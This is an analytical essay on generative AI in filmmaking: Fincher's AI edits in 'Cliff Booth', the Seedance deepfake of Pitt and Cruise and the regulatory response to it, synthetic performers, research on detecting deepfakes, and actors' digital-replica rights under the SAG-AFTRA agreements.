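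*Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* (Strange, 2026) quotes more examples that Fincher gave to *The Telegraph*. The lead actors, whom Strange identifies as Pitt and Scott Caan, weren't available for the beach sequence, so the crew filmed the background without them. Fincher's team later made surface scans of the actors, captured how they walked, and added them to the footage behind the lens flares.

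Most of these steps are ordinary digital-double work, and Fincher, as quoted, doesn't explain which of them used AI. AI may have turned the scans into photographic images, or it may have done much more. At least the figures' walk came from real people, and Strange's phrase "AI versions of actors" makes the figures sound more artificial than Fincher's description does.

Strange also reports that the scans helped Fincher de-age actors for flashbacks. Conventionally, an artist smooths wrinkles and reshapes the jaw in every frame, or replaces the whole head with a digital one. Newer systems learn from pictures of the actor when younger and generate a younger face that follows the expression in the footage. Strange doesn't say which method Fincher used, and he says the production de-aged actors in his own words, without quoting anyone.

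The use of AI on hair is also confirmed, though Fincher spoke of it hypothetically, asking why he shouldn't use AI if it could make a wig blow about like real hair in a moving car. *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu* (Lopez, 2026) lists wigs and eyelines (where actors are looking) among the things Fincher fixed in the film.

Much of the podcast concerned films Fincher might make later. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* reports that he imagined AI correcting missed focus and removing a hair that crossed an actor's eye. The Express Tribune also lists costumes, lighting and set details. These were hopes for the technology, so they aren't evidence of what he did to *Cliff Booth*.

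### What viewers and columnists added

Complaints about the film spread on Thursday 19 November, after early screenings. The filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso, who was "completely gutted", called its AI use some of the most blatant he had seen in a studio film. *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) lists what he thought he saw: faces that changed during a scene, strange physics, garbled fine lines, "full body performance swaps", and generated signs, fire and traffic. Others pointed to a trailer shot of two people on a wagon who seem to hold the reins of horses behind them.

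Lambie (2026), in *AI is the least of Cliff Booth's problems*, faults a moment when Caan's character falls from a roof onto a horse and somehow turns from his back into a riding position on the way down. He considers this a clear use of generative AI. He is less sure about the blood and muzzle flashes, which looked to him like a video game but might have been conventional computer graphics.

Some of these suspicions are probably right. According to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*, the film credits a "generative consultant", and Bloomberg reported in March that Affleck's company InterPositive had helped with a forthcoming Pitt film. Landymore says the Bloomberg report also named Fincher as a user of InterPositive's tools. This is good evidence that the production used generative AI, but it doesn't show which shots did. An unconvincing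 fall onto a horse could come from a video model, a poorly animated digital double or a clumsy join between two pieces of film.

Fincher described the beach scene as adding actors to an empty part of the picture rather than replacing one body with another, so it doesn't support Tomasso's claim about "performance swaps". Fincher also said, "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of". If that's true, viewers who search for obvious faults will miss many of the AI shots and blame AI for some mistakes that came from other tools or people.

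Viewers disagreed about how visible the problem was. *David Fincher Says He's No 'Luddite' When It Comes to AI* (Yee, 2026) quotes Tomasso as "shocked it's not in everyone's reviews", which implies that many reviewers either hadn't noticed or hadn't cared. The website Next Best Picture called the AI "an eyesore". Strange dislikes what Fincher did on the beach, but couldn't remember artificial-looking images ever taking him out of the film.

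Columnists then drew conclusions about Fincher himself. Lopez wrote that he had shot his reputation "in the face". Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire*, wondered whether the anger had led the 64-year-old director to say on a podcast that this could be his last film. It can't have done so if The A.V. Club is correct that he recorded the podcast before critics had seen the film. Because the podcast came out after the complaints, Fincher seemed to be starting to admit fault.

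AI probably didn't cause the film's main weaknesses either. Lambie found the plot thin, the central romance unconvincing and some dialogue scenes as hurried as television. He also thought Tarantino's script lacked suspense, which re-lipping can't add, even though it can improve the delivery of a line.

### Whether the behaviour is untouched

Fincher told *The Telegraph* that "there are no sliders that allow me to change performance" and that "the behavior is sacred". Face rigs normally have sliders, so the literal claim is doubtful for digital doubles in general. He may have meant that he refuses to use them. That would fit his approach after the popcorn commercial, when he wanted Pitt's own face to drive Benjamin's, with animators inventing as little as possible.

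The same preference led Fincher to use AI on the restored version of *Seven*, his 1995 thriller. SlashFilm reports that he had 14 or 15 takes of each camera set-up in a bar scene, but the best-acted one contained a late camera movement that overshot its target. He kept the performance and used AI to correct the camera movement.

His claim fits the beach scene fairly well, since the actors supplied the walk, but it fits the other changes less well. De-ageing can remove creases that help to express a smile or a frown. Correcting an eyeline can make a character look at someone he would otherwise have appeared to ignore. If the actor was looking at the wrong mark on set, the correction restores what he was trying to do, but the same tool could just as easily give him a glance he never intended. Glances matter to Fincher, who told Taubin that looking in the right direction was the most important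 part of Badalamenti's job.

Re-lipping is the hardest case for him. Suppose an actor says "I forgive you" with a cold stare in the fourth take and a warm voice in the ninth. Combining that stare and that voice creates a man whose eyes contradict his words. The result may be very effective, but the actor never played him that way. His scene partner may also be reacting to a different delivery of the line. The table compares re-lipping with older methods.

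| Method | Body and eyes | Mouth | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary take | Actor on set | Same take | Same take |
| ADR | Actor on set | Same take | Same actor, later in a studio |
| Foreign-language dubbing | Actor on set | Same take | Another actor |
| Aged Benjamin | Another actor's body; Pitt's expression on a digital head | Pitt, captured later | Pitt, recorded with his face |
| Re-lipping | Actor on set | Generated by software | Same actor, another take |

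In *Benjamin Button*, Pitt's face and voice came from the same performance, though the body was someone else's. A re-lipped shot uses one actor throughout, but the voice and face come from different performances. It is the only method in the table in which nobody made the mouth movements the audience sees.

Fincher's claim is therefore true in a limited sense. As he describes it, he chose among things his actors had done rather than asking the software for a sadder look. But an actor's behaviour includes how the voice and face work together, and re-lipping changes that.

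### Editing, dubbing and Fincher's defence

The best answer to this objection is that film performances have always been assembled. An editor may take a reaction from one take and a reply from another, or use a better reading of a line over a shot of the back of the speaker's head. Effects artists can join the left half of one take to the right half of another, so that two actors' good performances from different takes appear in the same shot. Dubbing replaces the actor's whole voice, so a re-lipped line keeps more of the original performance than a dubbed one does.

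In an ordinary edit, however, the editor has to use a shot where the mouth matches the words, or hide the mouth. Re-lipping removes that restriction, so a director can keep the camera on a face and still choose any voice. For ADR, the actor has to come to the studio, and can argue about the line or try another reading. A director can re-lip existing takes without the actor present, and the actor loses a day's paid work unless the contract provides otherwise.

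Fincher told *The Telegraph* that *Benjamin Button* was harder to make and "much more opaque", and that people who hate AI should have regarded its techniques as "a moral transgression". He is right that artificial faces existed before 2026. But the comparison leaves out common complaints about how developers train generative systems and whose work those systems replace. Lambie describes the technology as based on "pilfering other people's work". Affleck says InterPositive shot its own training footage, which may answer that charge for its model, but it isn't clear whether Fincher also used other models.

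The complaint about labour is harder to dismiss, because Fincher wants smaller crews. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher "could see" Cliff Booth being his last movie* reports that, in the podcast, he denied being against paying people but criticised the industry's habit of throwing "manpower" at problems. He objected to having eighty people around him simply because that was how productions worked. Creating *Benjamin Button*'s digital head employed 155 people. If software now allows a fraction of that number to do a similar job, the two techniques may look alike to audiences but not to effects artists, because fewer of them would have work.

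Fincher also expects actors to repeat themselves less. He described shooting the main view of a scene 20 or 25 times and then letting AI handle some of the variations. *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying, "People will only have to do it 15 times". It is unclear whether he meant 15 instead of 25 or 15 for each of the other camera positions. *Cliff Booth* does little to clarify this, because its crew still worked 12-hour days. Fincher had considered limiting himself to five or six takes, but Tarantino wanted Fincher's usual method, according to The A.V. Club's *Quentin Tarantino wanted the full David Fincher experience on Cliff Booth*.

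His enthusiasm for AI has limits. SlashFilm's *Why Director David Fincher Isn't Worried About AI* quotes an earlier interview in which he said that AI pictures always looked like a "low-rent version" of cinematographer Roger Deakins's work. His later use of AI is consistent with that view, since he used it to change footage he had planned and shot. He told *The Telegraph* that he would never let a laptop decide where to put the camera.

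Another director, Maggie Gyllenhaal, experimented with AI on Dakota Johnson's portrayal of Marilyn Monroe in the short film *Flesh Impact* but decided against it because she found Johnson's acting sufficient, according to The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film*.

### How Pitt's own test applies

Pitt was concerned in August that an AI performance might not contain his choices. His choices clearly shaped the performance in *Benjamin Button*. He saw the edited film, asked for changes and then decided what Benjamin's face would do. Fincher doubted one of Pitt's wilder expressions, a scrunched-up grimace like Popeye's, until he saw it on the old man's head and found it perfect.

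A re-lipped line in *Cliff Booth* is less clear-cut. Every reading would come from the actor, but Fincher would choose which vocal reading to pair with which facial performance. Directors and editors have similarly chosen among Pitt's takes throughout his career, and as a producer of this film he was better placed than most actors to object. His remark in August seems to be about performances made without him, not re-lipped ones. A supporting actor whose line the director changes in the same way may have had no say.

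### Where the $120 million went

Strange says *Cliff Booth* cost roughly $120 million. He reports that about $40 million went to Pitt and another $40 million to Fincher and Tarantino together, leaving $40 million for everything else, including the rest of the cast. He doesn't name a source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. At $120 million, the film is well above Pitt's range for a mid-budget film.

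Strange compares the remaining $40 million with the budgets of the hits *Knives Out* and *John Wick: Chapter 2*. But those budgets also covered pay for the director and the stars, while *Cliff Booth* had $40 million left after paying its three most expensive people. That is generous for a film that Strange himself thinks looks like a "premium indie".

He is "certain" that AI saved Fincher millions, but he gives no calculation. If it saved $5 million, the film would have cost $125 million without it, about 4% more. The beach scene alone can't account for much of that. Even if we assume another day of filming there would have cost $300,000, that is a quarter of 1% of the budget. Fincher could also have filmed doubles from behind. Strange would have preferred that, and it would have given two people a day's work.

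These figures make it hard to accept Sarandos's statement that AI made the film possible, at least judging by the uses Fincher has described. Studios rarely decide whether to make a film because of wigs, eyelines or a walk on a beach. Sarandos may have meant other work that Fincher hasn't discussed, or what Netflix was willing to spend.

Ticket sales won't settle the matter, because the film's small cinema release was never meant to earn back $120 million. Strange counts 252 cinemas and a 28-day window before streaming. That window matches the gap between Netflix's two release dates, although the exclusive IMAX run was to last only two weeks.

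The pay is also larger than it might have been at a traditional studio. Streaming services usually pay stars more upfront because there is little box-office profit to share later. To bring *Cliff Booth* down to $90 million, the top of Pitt's range, AI would have had to cut $30 million of the $40 million that didn't go to Pitt, Fincher and Tarantino. The profit-sharing that The Ankler's dealmakers recommend could have saved more. If the three had halved their fees in return for a share of the profits, the film would have cost $80 million.

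## Generating an actor from a text prompt

On 10 February 2026, the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second video on X showing Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fistfight on a rooftop. Neither actor took part in it, whereas the actors in *Cliff Booth* had agreed to be in the film, and most of what Fincher altered was footage of them acting. Robinson, an Oscar nominee for a short film in 2002, made the video with Seedance 2.0, a video model that ByteDance had released in China days earlier. He wrote that it was "a 2 line prompt".

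The clip soon had more than a million views. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool & Wolverine*, reposted it with the comment "It's likely over for us". *Tom Cruise-Brad Pitt AI Fight Scene Polarizes Hollywood* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that Reese expected one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film that nobody could distinguish from a Hollywood release. Robinson then posted a second video, in which the two men talk and one accuses the other of murder.

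The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected to the use of its members' faces, saying that Seedance disregarded "basic principles of consent". Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about Disney characters, and Paramount sent one a day later alleging "blatant infringement", TechSpot reported. Both studios were defending films and characters they own. Neither Pitt nor Cruise had commented publicly by 16 February, according to The New Daily (2026).

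### Two lines, or two stuntmen

Within about a week, Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, challenged Robinson's account. He said he had found footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same fight in front of a green screen, which Seedance had used to demonstrate an anime-style scene. Kotaku reports that he put the two fights side by side in a YouTube video. He suspected that the input had combined two typed lines with the stunt footage and pictures of the stars' faces.

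The matching choreography is strong evidence. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* couldn't find the stunt footage on Seedance's site, where many links were broken, but found the comparison convincing. Peterson's other arguments are weaker. Redmond (2026), in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, quotes him as saying that the punches visibly miss, as they do when stunt performers protect each other, and that a purely generated fight would have no reason to include missed punches. But a video model learns what fights look like from films, where most punches miss. Peterson also thought video models were too poor at handheld camera movement to have produced the clip unaided. That was a reasonable view of older models, but it doesn't prove that a new one couldn't have done it.

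Robinson may therefore have told the literal truth about his two lines but left out the material that mattered most. Redmond goes too far in calling the clip "fake AI", because even by Peterson's account the software replaced the stuntmen's faces and created the rooftop. Redmond also assumes that ByteDance arranged the stunt, which Peterson's evidence does not show.

If Peterson is right, two people worked out the timing of the fight and performed it, and the software made them look like Pitt and Cruise. The method would then resemble the one used for the aged Benjamin Button, which put Pitt's face on another man's body, except that Pitt didn't supply the expressions for the fight. ByteDance now advertises this way of working. Its *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), which introduced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, says users can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips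 at once, and lists motion references and green-screen editing among the improvements.

### A famous face without a scan

A video model can produce a recognisable star in two ways, and neither needs a body scan.

One way to generate a known actor relies on the training clips and their written descriptions, where a film star appears many times under his own name. The network estimates the noise in those clips more accurately if it associates the words "Brad Pitt" with a particular jaw, hairline and way of squinting. After enough examples from different angles and at different ages, it can produce his face in positions that were never filmed. The name in the prompt pushes each step of generation towards the learned pattern. The network doesn't normally look up a stored photograph or build a digital head.

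The other way is to supply reference pictures, from which the model can copy details such as the shape of a nose or the colour of a jacket into each new frame. This works for people who aren't in the model's training data, and the user doesn't have to type a name.

The two can also combine, as a Chinese technology influencer found when Seedance 2.0 opened for testing. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that he gave it a single photo and got back a video with his own voice, his office and a view of himself from behind. A photo of a face contains no information about the voice, and he was a popular video maker, so the likeliest explanation is that the model had been trained on his videos and matched his face to them.

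Destroying his scans therefore gave Pitt little protection from copies of this kind, because his films show him from many angles over more than thirty years and anyone can get hold of them. A scan is still far better for exact work, because it records the position of every point on his face. A generated face is only made to look like him, and it may look right in one shot and slightly wrong in the next. ByteDance acknowledged that Seedance 2.0 had trouble with fine detail and with keeping several people consistent, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. In August, TMTPost's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* tested Seedance 2.5 and found its videos longer and steadier, but still short on detail.

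Filmmakers have found ways round the problem. Kavan Cardoza makes the fantasy series *The Chronicle of Bones* alone with Seedance. To create one character, he photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered jacket, had the software turn the photos into a stylised figure, then used those pictures as references for every later shot. Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* reports that he did the same for the rest of the cast. He now depends on Seedance because it keeps his characters consistent.

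### From cease-and-desist letters to an agreement

ByteDance began restricting Seedance 2.0 within three days of its release, after the influencer's demonstration. On 12 February, Charles Rivkin, head of the studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association, accused the company of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day (Motion Picture Association, 2026). Screen Daily reported that ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards on intellectual property and likeness. The association still sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

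Japan opened an investigation into Seedance 2.0, according to the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026), and two American senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, asked ByteDance to shut the model down. *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* cites a user who claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in Pitt's racing film *F1* for nine cents. At the $9 a minute that the Miami Herald gives for Seedance video with sound, nine cents buys about 0.6 seconds, so the shot must have been very short or the setting very cheap. The user was also copying a shot that a film crew had already designed and paid for.

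In late March, ByteDance began releasing Seedance 2.0 abroad with new limits. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the model would no longer generate video from images or footage of real faces, and that its output would carry visible and invisible watermarks. The ban prevents users from making a fake Pitt from uploaded images of him, but not from a text prompt if the model learned his face in training. To prevent that, ByteDance has to filter prompts or check the finished video. Testers found that inventive prompts could still produce "likeness-adjacent" characters, who resemble a real person without quite copying them.

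On 17 August, a week after *Esquire* published Pitt's interview, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed an agreement on safeguards. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) says that it covers ByteDance's video and image models, and that both sides will keep working on the protections. VideoAge International reported that Rivkin called it a memorandum of understanding. Such documents usually record intentions more than they create enforceable duties. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that, according to the association, ByteDance had already acted on its feedback. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* says that tests reported by Deadline found Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's property.

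The agreement is between a developer and the studios. Actors benefit from its filters on faces, but the group that negotiated it represents companies that might want to generate actors themselves. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that, in a separate case, a court ruled in October that ByteDance must face claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train earlier models such as MagicVideo. That case isn't about the clip, but its outcome could affect what data future models are trained on.

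Hollywood has been trying Seedance despite having denounced it. The animation producer Joel Kuwahara, quoted in the Miami Herald, said that many studios hadn't approved the tool but were letting people use it on a "don't ask, don't tell" basis. ByteDance has talked privately about financing AI films, and the director Jason Zada said it had quoted some major studios $2 million for unrestricted access. Amit Jain, who runs the rival company Luma, thinks Disney would never use a Chinese model for a film like *Snow White*. He has an interest in saying so, though the legal and political risks he mentions are real.

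### Searching for a performance

In August, Pitt accepted that a storyteller able to "mine through whatever AI provides" could get a usable performance, but he thought the performance might lack what he had found by playing the part. His argument assumes that actors discover things nobody asked for, and that a person choosing among generated versions won't discover them.

Choosing is a large part of directing, as Fincher's many takes show. A director who goes through 50 generated versions of a reaction, rejects 49 and asks for more doubt in the remaining one is using much the same judgement. Zada already works this way on his horror film *Terrarium*. He writes, casts, prompts and edits at once, and changes the script after seeing the "dailies" that the software generated that day.

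But directors also need actors to give them something worth choosing. Fincher doubted Pitt's Popeye-like grimace in *Benjamin Button* at first, and he probably wouldn't have asked for it. If it had been one of 50 generated expressions, he might well have rejected it at a glance. Pitt could argue for it because he had a reason for doing it.

A video model can produce surprises too, since each run starts from different random numbers, but they are less likely to be useful. A request for grief makes the model favour what usually accompanies that word in the training clips, such as tears and a lowered head. Suppose one version in 1,000 contains an odd gesture that would make the scene work. A director who looks at 50 versions has about a 5% chance of seeing it, and then has to recognise its value. Asking for odder versions would improve the odds, but a director would probably do that only if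 they already suspected the scene needed something odd.

None of this proves that the audience needs the discovery to be *Pitt's*. Viewers see the grimace but not how it came about, so they wouldn't miss his part in choosing it. Animated characters move people to tears although animators make most of the choices about their faces. A patient director could do the same for a generated man, and a viewer who had never heard of Pitt would lose nothing. Pitt's reservation is about whose performance it would be, and he is plainly right about that. But it gives no reason to expect a worse film unless the person at the computer is a worse actor than he is.

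Good directors aren't necessarily good at inventing a character's every glance, which is why they hire actors. Zada plans to film *Terrarium* with union actors on a soundstage first and then decide which parts to generate, although the Miami Herald also quotes a plan to generate the whole film. If he does film the actors, they will have worked out much of the performance before the software generates anything.

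### Why a fight is an easy test

The clip lasts fifteen seconds, about 0.2% of a two-hour film. Its subject also suited the software, because the audience already knew both men, so their faces only had to be recognisable, and neither had to listen, change his mind or hide what he felt. Robinson's clip replaced the two actors in a fight, which stunt doubles often perform for stars in ordinary films. If Peterson is right, two other people stood in for the actors in this clip too.

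The price of AI video won't protect leading actors for long. If a lead is on screen for an hour, the role comes to 240 clips of 15 seconds. Zada estimates that 15 seconds of high-definition video costs $5, so fifty versions of every clip would cost $60,000 and take 50 hours to watch. Even ten times as many versions would cost $600,000, far less than a star's fee of $20 million.

The need for a coherent performance may protect actors for longer. A hesitation in the tenth minute of a film may matter only because of a lie in the ninetieth. With 50 versions of each of 240 clips, the number of possible combinations has more than 400 digits, so nobody can compare them all to find the best performance. The director has to choose each clip with a complete idea of the character in mind. An actor brings such an idea to the set, and all the takes from one day tend to share it, whereas generated versions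 share only what the prompt and reference pictures specify.

ByteDance is working on the parts of this problem that training can improve. Seedance 2.5 doubled the length of a single clip to 30 seconds and lets users extend it into a video of several minutes. The 4K version, which 20 studios and directors began testing in October, focuses on finer facial cues and subtle movement, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). These changes should make a generated close-up more believable, but they don't supply the character's reason for hesitating.

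Productions also seem to use the software for things other than actors. In November, a promotional column in DoNews named two popular Chinese television dramas that had used Seedance, and its leading examples of what the software was used for were a seal and a mudslide. The column also says that the German director Tom Tykwer is exploring ways to combine live acting with generated images, which again keeps the actors.

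### Tilly Norwood and Val Kilmer

Robinson's clip copied living men without their consent, but Tilly Norwood, the "actress" from the production studio Particle6, isn't a copy of anyone in particular. Eline Van der Velden, the Dutch actor and producer who founded the studio, presented Norwood to the film industry in Zurich in September 2025 and said talent agents were interested. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and that the software had been trained on the work of performers who had neither agreed nor been paid.

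Pitt's objection doesn't apply to Norwood, because she makes no choices of her own for a director to leave out. Van der Velden's team makes all the choices, as animators would. But a producer who casts Norwood to save a star's fee also gives up much of the audience and investment a star attracts. People buy tickets to see Pitt because they have liked him before, and investors put money into a film because he is in it.

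The director Coerte Voorhees cast Val Kilmer in the independent film *As Deep as the Grave* years before the actor died in April 2025, but Kilmer was too ill to shoot his scenes. Voorhees's team used AI to create his performance, with the consent of Kilmer's estate and the support of his daughter Mercedes.

Kilmer had wanted the part, which makes this much easier to defend than the rooftop fight, but it is also the clearest case of the loss Pitt described. Kilmer accepted the role but never got to work out how to play it, and his family's consent can't make up for that. The filmmakers could study his earlier work to guess how he might have delivered a line, but they would be choosing from what he had already done, and an actor like him might have tried something new.

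### Whether viewers can tell

Experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting generated faces. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid asked 315 people to tell real portraits from artificial ones. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, given training and feedback after each answer, were right 59% of the time. A third group of 223 rated the faces' trustworthiness from 1 to 7, averaging 4.82 for the artificial ones and 4.48 for the real ones.

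Those were still pictures of people who didn't exist, so the results apply better to Norwood than to Pitt. Video apparently offers only a few more clues. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people identified fakes correctly about 56% of the time overall and 57% of the time for video. The margin of error on the overall figure included chance. Most of that research predates the current video models. In January 2026 Runway, which sells a video model, reported that over 90% of roughly 1,000 people couldn't reliably tell its short clips from real footage. The company had a commercial interest in publishing that result, but it is consistent with the academic ones.

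A famous actor like Pitt should be harder to fake than a stranger, because viewers know how he walks and talks. But an audience that paid to see him won't be looking for a fake.

All these experiments measured whether people thought an image was real, which is a poor measure of acting. A viewer can believe a face is real and still find the person dull, or cry over a character who is obviously a drawing. Trustworthiness ratings are a little more relevant, since casting depends partly on first impressions, but they don't measure whether a face can hold attention through a two-hour story.

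The audience for Cardoza's series gives a rough idea of what viewers will accept. Its episodes run for up to 30 minutes, have a large cast of invented characters and average 3 million views on YouTube. Cardoza can't afford Brad Pitt, but he expects to get a synthetic actor "just as good" one day. His view counts show that many people will start watching generated performers in a free fantasy serial, but not how many stay to the end or whether they come for the acting.

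## Who owns an actor's scans and digital likeness

Unlike Cardoza, who invents his characters, a studio that wants to use Brad Pitt's face usually needs permission. Cooper-Fiske reported that Pitt kept control of his likeness by owning his body scans under his contracts and having them destroyed.

Such a contract reverses the normal arrangement. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which the actors' union wrote after its 2023 strike, explains that the employer legally owns everything it creates from an actor's work on a film, including any digital replica, the term in contracts and laws for a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance. For most of the 20 years Pitt was talking about, a star who could write his own rule on replicas had good reason to do so, because the union's contract had no specific terms for them. Producers could make scanning a condition of the job, hide the permission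 in the small print and scan an actor without warning during the shoot.

### Four things people call ownership

Matthew McConaughey gave performers similar advice at a CNN event, telling a student to "own yourself. Your voice, your likeness, whatever you've got" (Fortune, 2026). No single legal right covers all of that, so an actor who wants to own a digital self has to consider who holds the files, who owns the copyright, who controls commercial use of the actor's identity, and who can approve a new performance.

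Possession of the files matters most in practice, because anyone who has them can put the actor's digital double in another shot, even if a contract makes someone else the owner. A scanning session produces thousands of photographs as well as the finished double, and the scanning company, several effects houses and whoever stores the studio's backups may all hold copies. The success of Pitt's instruction to destroy his scans therefore depended on the people who carried it out, and he can hardly have checked every backup himself.

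Copyright lets the owner of a creative work stop others from copying it, but it doesn't cover a face and may not cover an accurate scan of one. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), an American appeals court ruled that detailed digital models of Toyota's cars had no copyright, because the company that built them had only tried to reproduce the cars' shapes faithfully. A faithful digital model of Pitt's head may lack copyright for the same reason. Lighting the photographs, painting the skin and designing the hair involve more creative choice, so those parts are more likely to qualify. The studio also owns the copyright in the finished film, even if the scan is destroyed.

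The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it comes from state law and varies by state. It works best against advertisers. Films have much more freedom because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects them as speech. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim over the television series *Feud*, which had portrayed her without permission. But another actress played de Havilland in the series, and a court might be less tolerant of a digital double that viewers took for the real star.

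Permission to create a new performance from an actor's scans usually comes from a contract. The actors' union focused on this permission because a studio can have the scan files and the copyright without it.

### The union's 2023 rules

Under the 2023 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, the employer keeps ownership of an actor's digital replica but needs the actor's consent for most uses of it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) compares this with residuals, the payments actors receive when a film reaches a new market. The studio owns the film but can use it only on the terms it agreed with the union.

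The terms depend on how a replica was made. An employment-based replica is one that a producer makes in connection with an actor's job on a particular film, often from a scan. The equivalent for extras is called a background actor replica. An independently created replica is made outside of any film job, and a producer uses it in a film the actor isn't otherwise working on. An actor might commission one and license it to producers, and Pitt may have had something close to this in mind when he said he should have kept his scans. But his old scans might not have qualified, because the union permanently treats a replica first made for a particular film as employment-based.

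A producer has to give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or ask at the time of hiring if the job starts sooner. The contract must include a conspicuous, "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and the actor has to sign or initial it separately. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer can't get blanket consent for future films when hiring an actor, and has to ask again before each new project. The main exception is for something like a trilogy, where an actor can agree to all three films at once if the contract names them and describes the use in each, and the actor has a job on all of them. Consent doesn't automatically end when the actor dies. If an actor died without giving it, the producer has to ask the estate or the union.

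Time spent being scanned counts as work. An actor who comes in only for a scan normally gets a full day's pay. The table lists the additional pay for using the replica under the 2023 terms.

| Type of replica | Pay in the film it was made for | Pay in another film |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-based | The days the actor would have worked, at the actor's own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher | Negotiable, but at least the minimum for a day performer |
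| Background actor | Nothing beyond the pay for making the replica | Negotiable, but at least the daily minimum for extras |
| Independently created | Not applicable | Negotiable, with no minimum |

Suppose an actor earns $30,000 for ten days on a film, and the producer then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken three more days. She gets another $9,000, plus any residuals she would have earned by doing the work herself. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, so the number may be disputed.

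Under Schedule F of the union's contract, stars on large flat fees get no extra pay when a film they're acting in uses their digital replica, because the fee already covers it. Under these rules, using Pitt's scan in the beach scene of *Cliff Booth* would have required his consent but probably earned him nothing more.

Extras are in a weaker position, because the producer can reuse an extra's replica throughout a film for no further payment. But the agreement bars producers from using replicas to fill the quota of extras they must hire, and from scanning someone for a day to avoid employing that person for a week. If the replica is used in a principal role, the producer has to pay the extra as a principal.

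The consent rule also covers older scans. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) tells actors scanned on earlier films that producers must get informed consent for any new use. Many old contracts had a clause allowing use of the actor's "simulated likeness and voice". The union considers such clauses void where they conflict with its agreement, but acknowledges in its FAQs that no arbitrator has ruled on the issue.

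Actors have much less control over changes to scenes they did perform. After the shoot, producers can alter timing, pitch, continuity and wardrobe and make "an adjustment in dialogue" without asking. The union describes these exceptions as room to "fix it in post". Changing an actor's lip movements in the fourth take to match a line from the ninth probably falls within these exceptions, since the actor performed both takes from the same script. A supporting actor in *Cliff Booth* who disliked the combination would have had little basis to object, unless the actor's own contract was stricter.

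### What changed in 2026

On 4 June 2026, union members approved a new agreement that runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% voted in favour. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes on AI, the most important of which concerns replicas that can be made without a scan.

By 2026, producers could build a replica from footage they had already shot for a film. The union's guide to the 2023 terms described employment-based replicas as those made with the actor's participation, so a producer might have argued that the rules didn't cover a copy made from footage alone. The new agreement treats such a copy as employment-based and requires the same consent and pay. Without this change, the 2023 rules would have lost much of their value as video models improved.

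The agreement also narrows the changes producers can make to an existing scene without the actor's consent. Changes must still stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", but "scripted" now means a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene, so a line written months later doesn't count.

Producers now have to pay at least the day performer rate to use an independently created replica, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them. The minimum makes little difference to Pitt, who would charge far more, but it stops producers from paying a little-known actor $50 for a replica that replaces a day's work.

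For films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to dub them into another language using a replica. The 2023 agreement allowed this without consent. It also let a studio keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. Studios can no longer do so where consent is required and the actor could have refused to work.

The 2023 agreement had no terms on storing replicas. Producers must now restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps against theft and copying. If a producer sells a replica, it remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union accepts the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the rules. These duties give ordinary actors part of what Pitt wanted from his clause, but the summary includes no right to have a replica deleted.

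Some of the gains are limited. A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for seeking a scan but doesn't automatically have to disclose it. A studio that is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a public AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. The clause doesn't require the actors' consent, and it doesn't cover a studio that trains its own private tools, as Netflix can through InterPositive.

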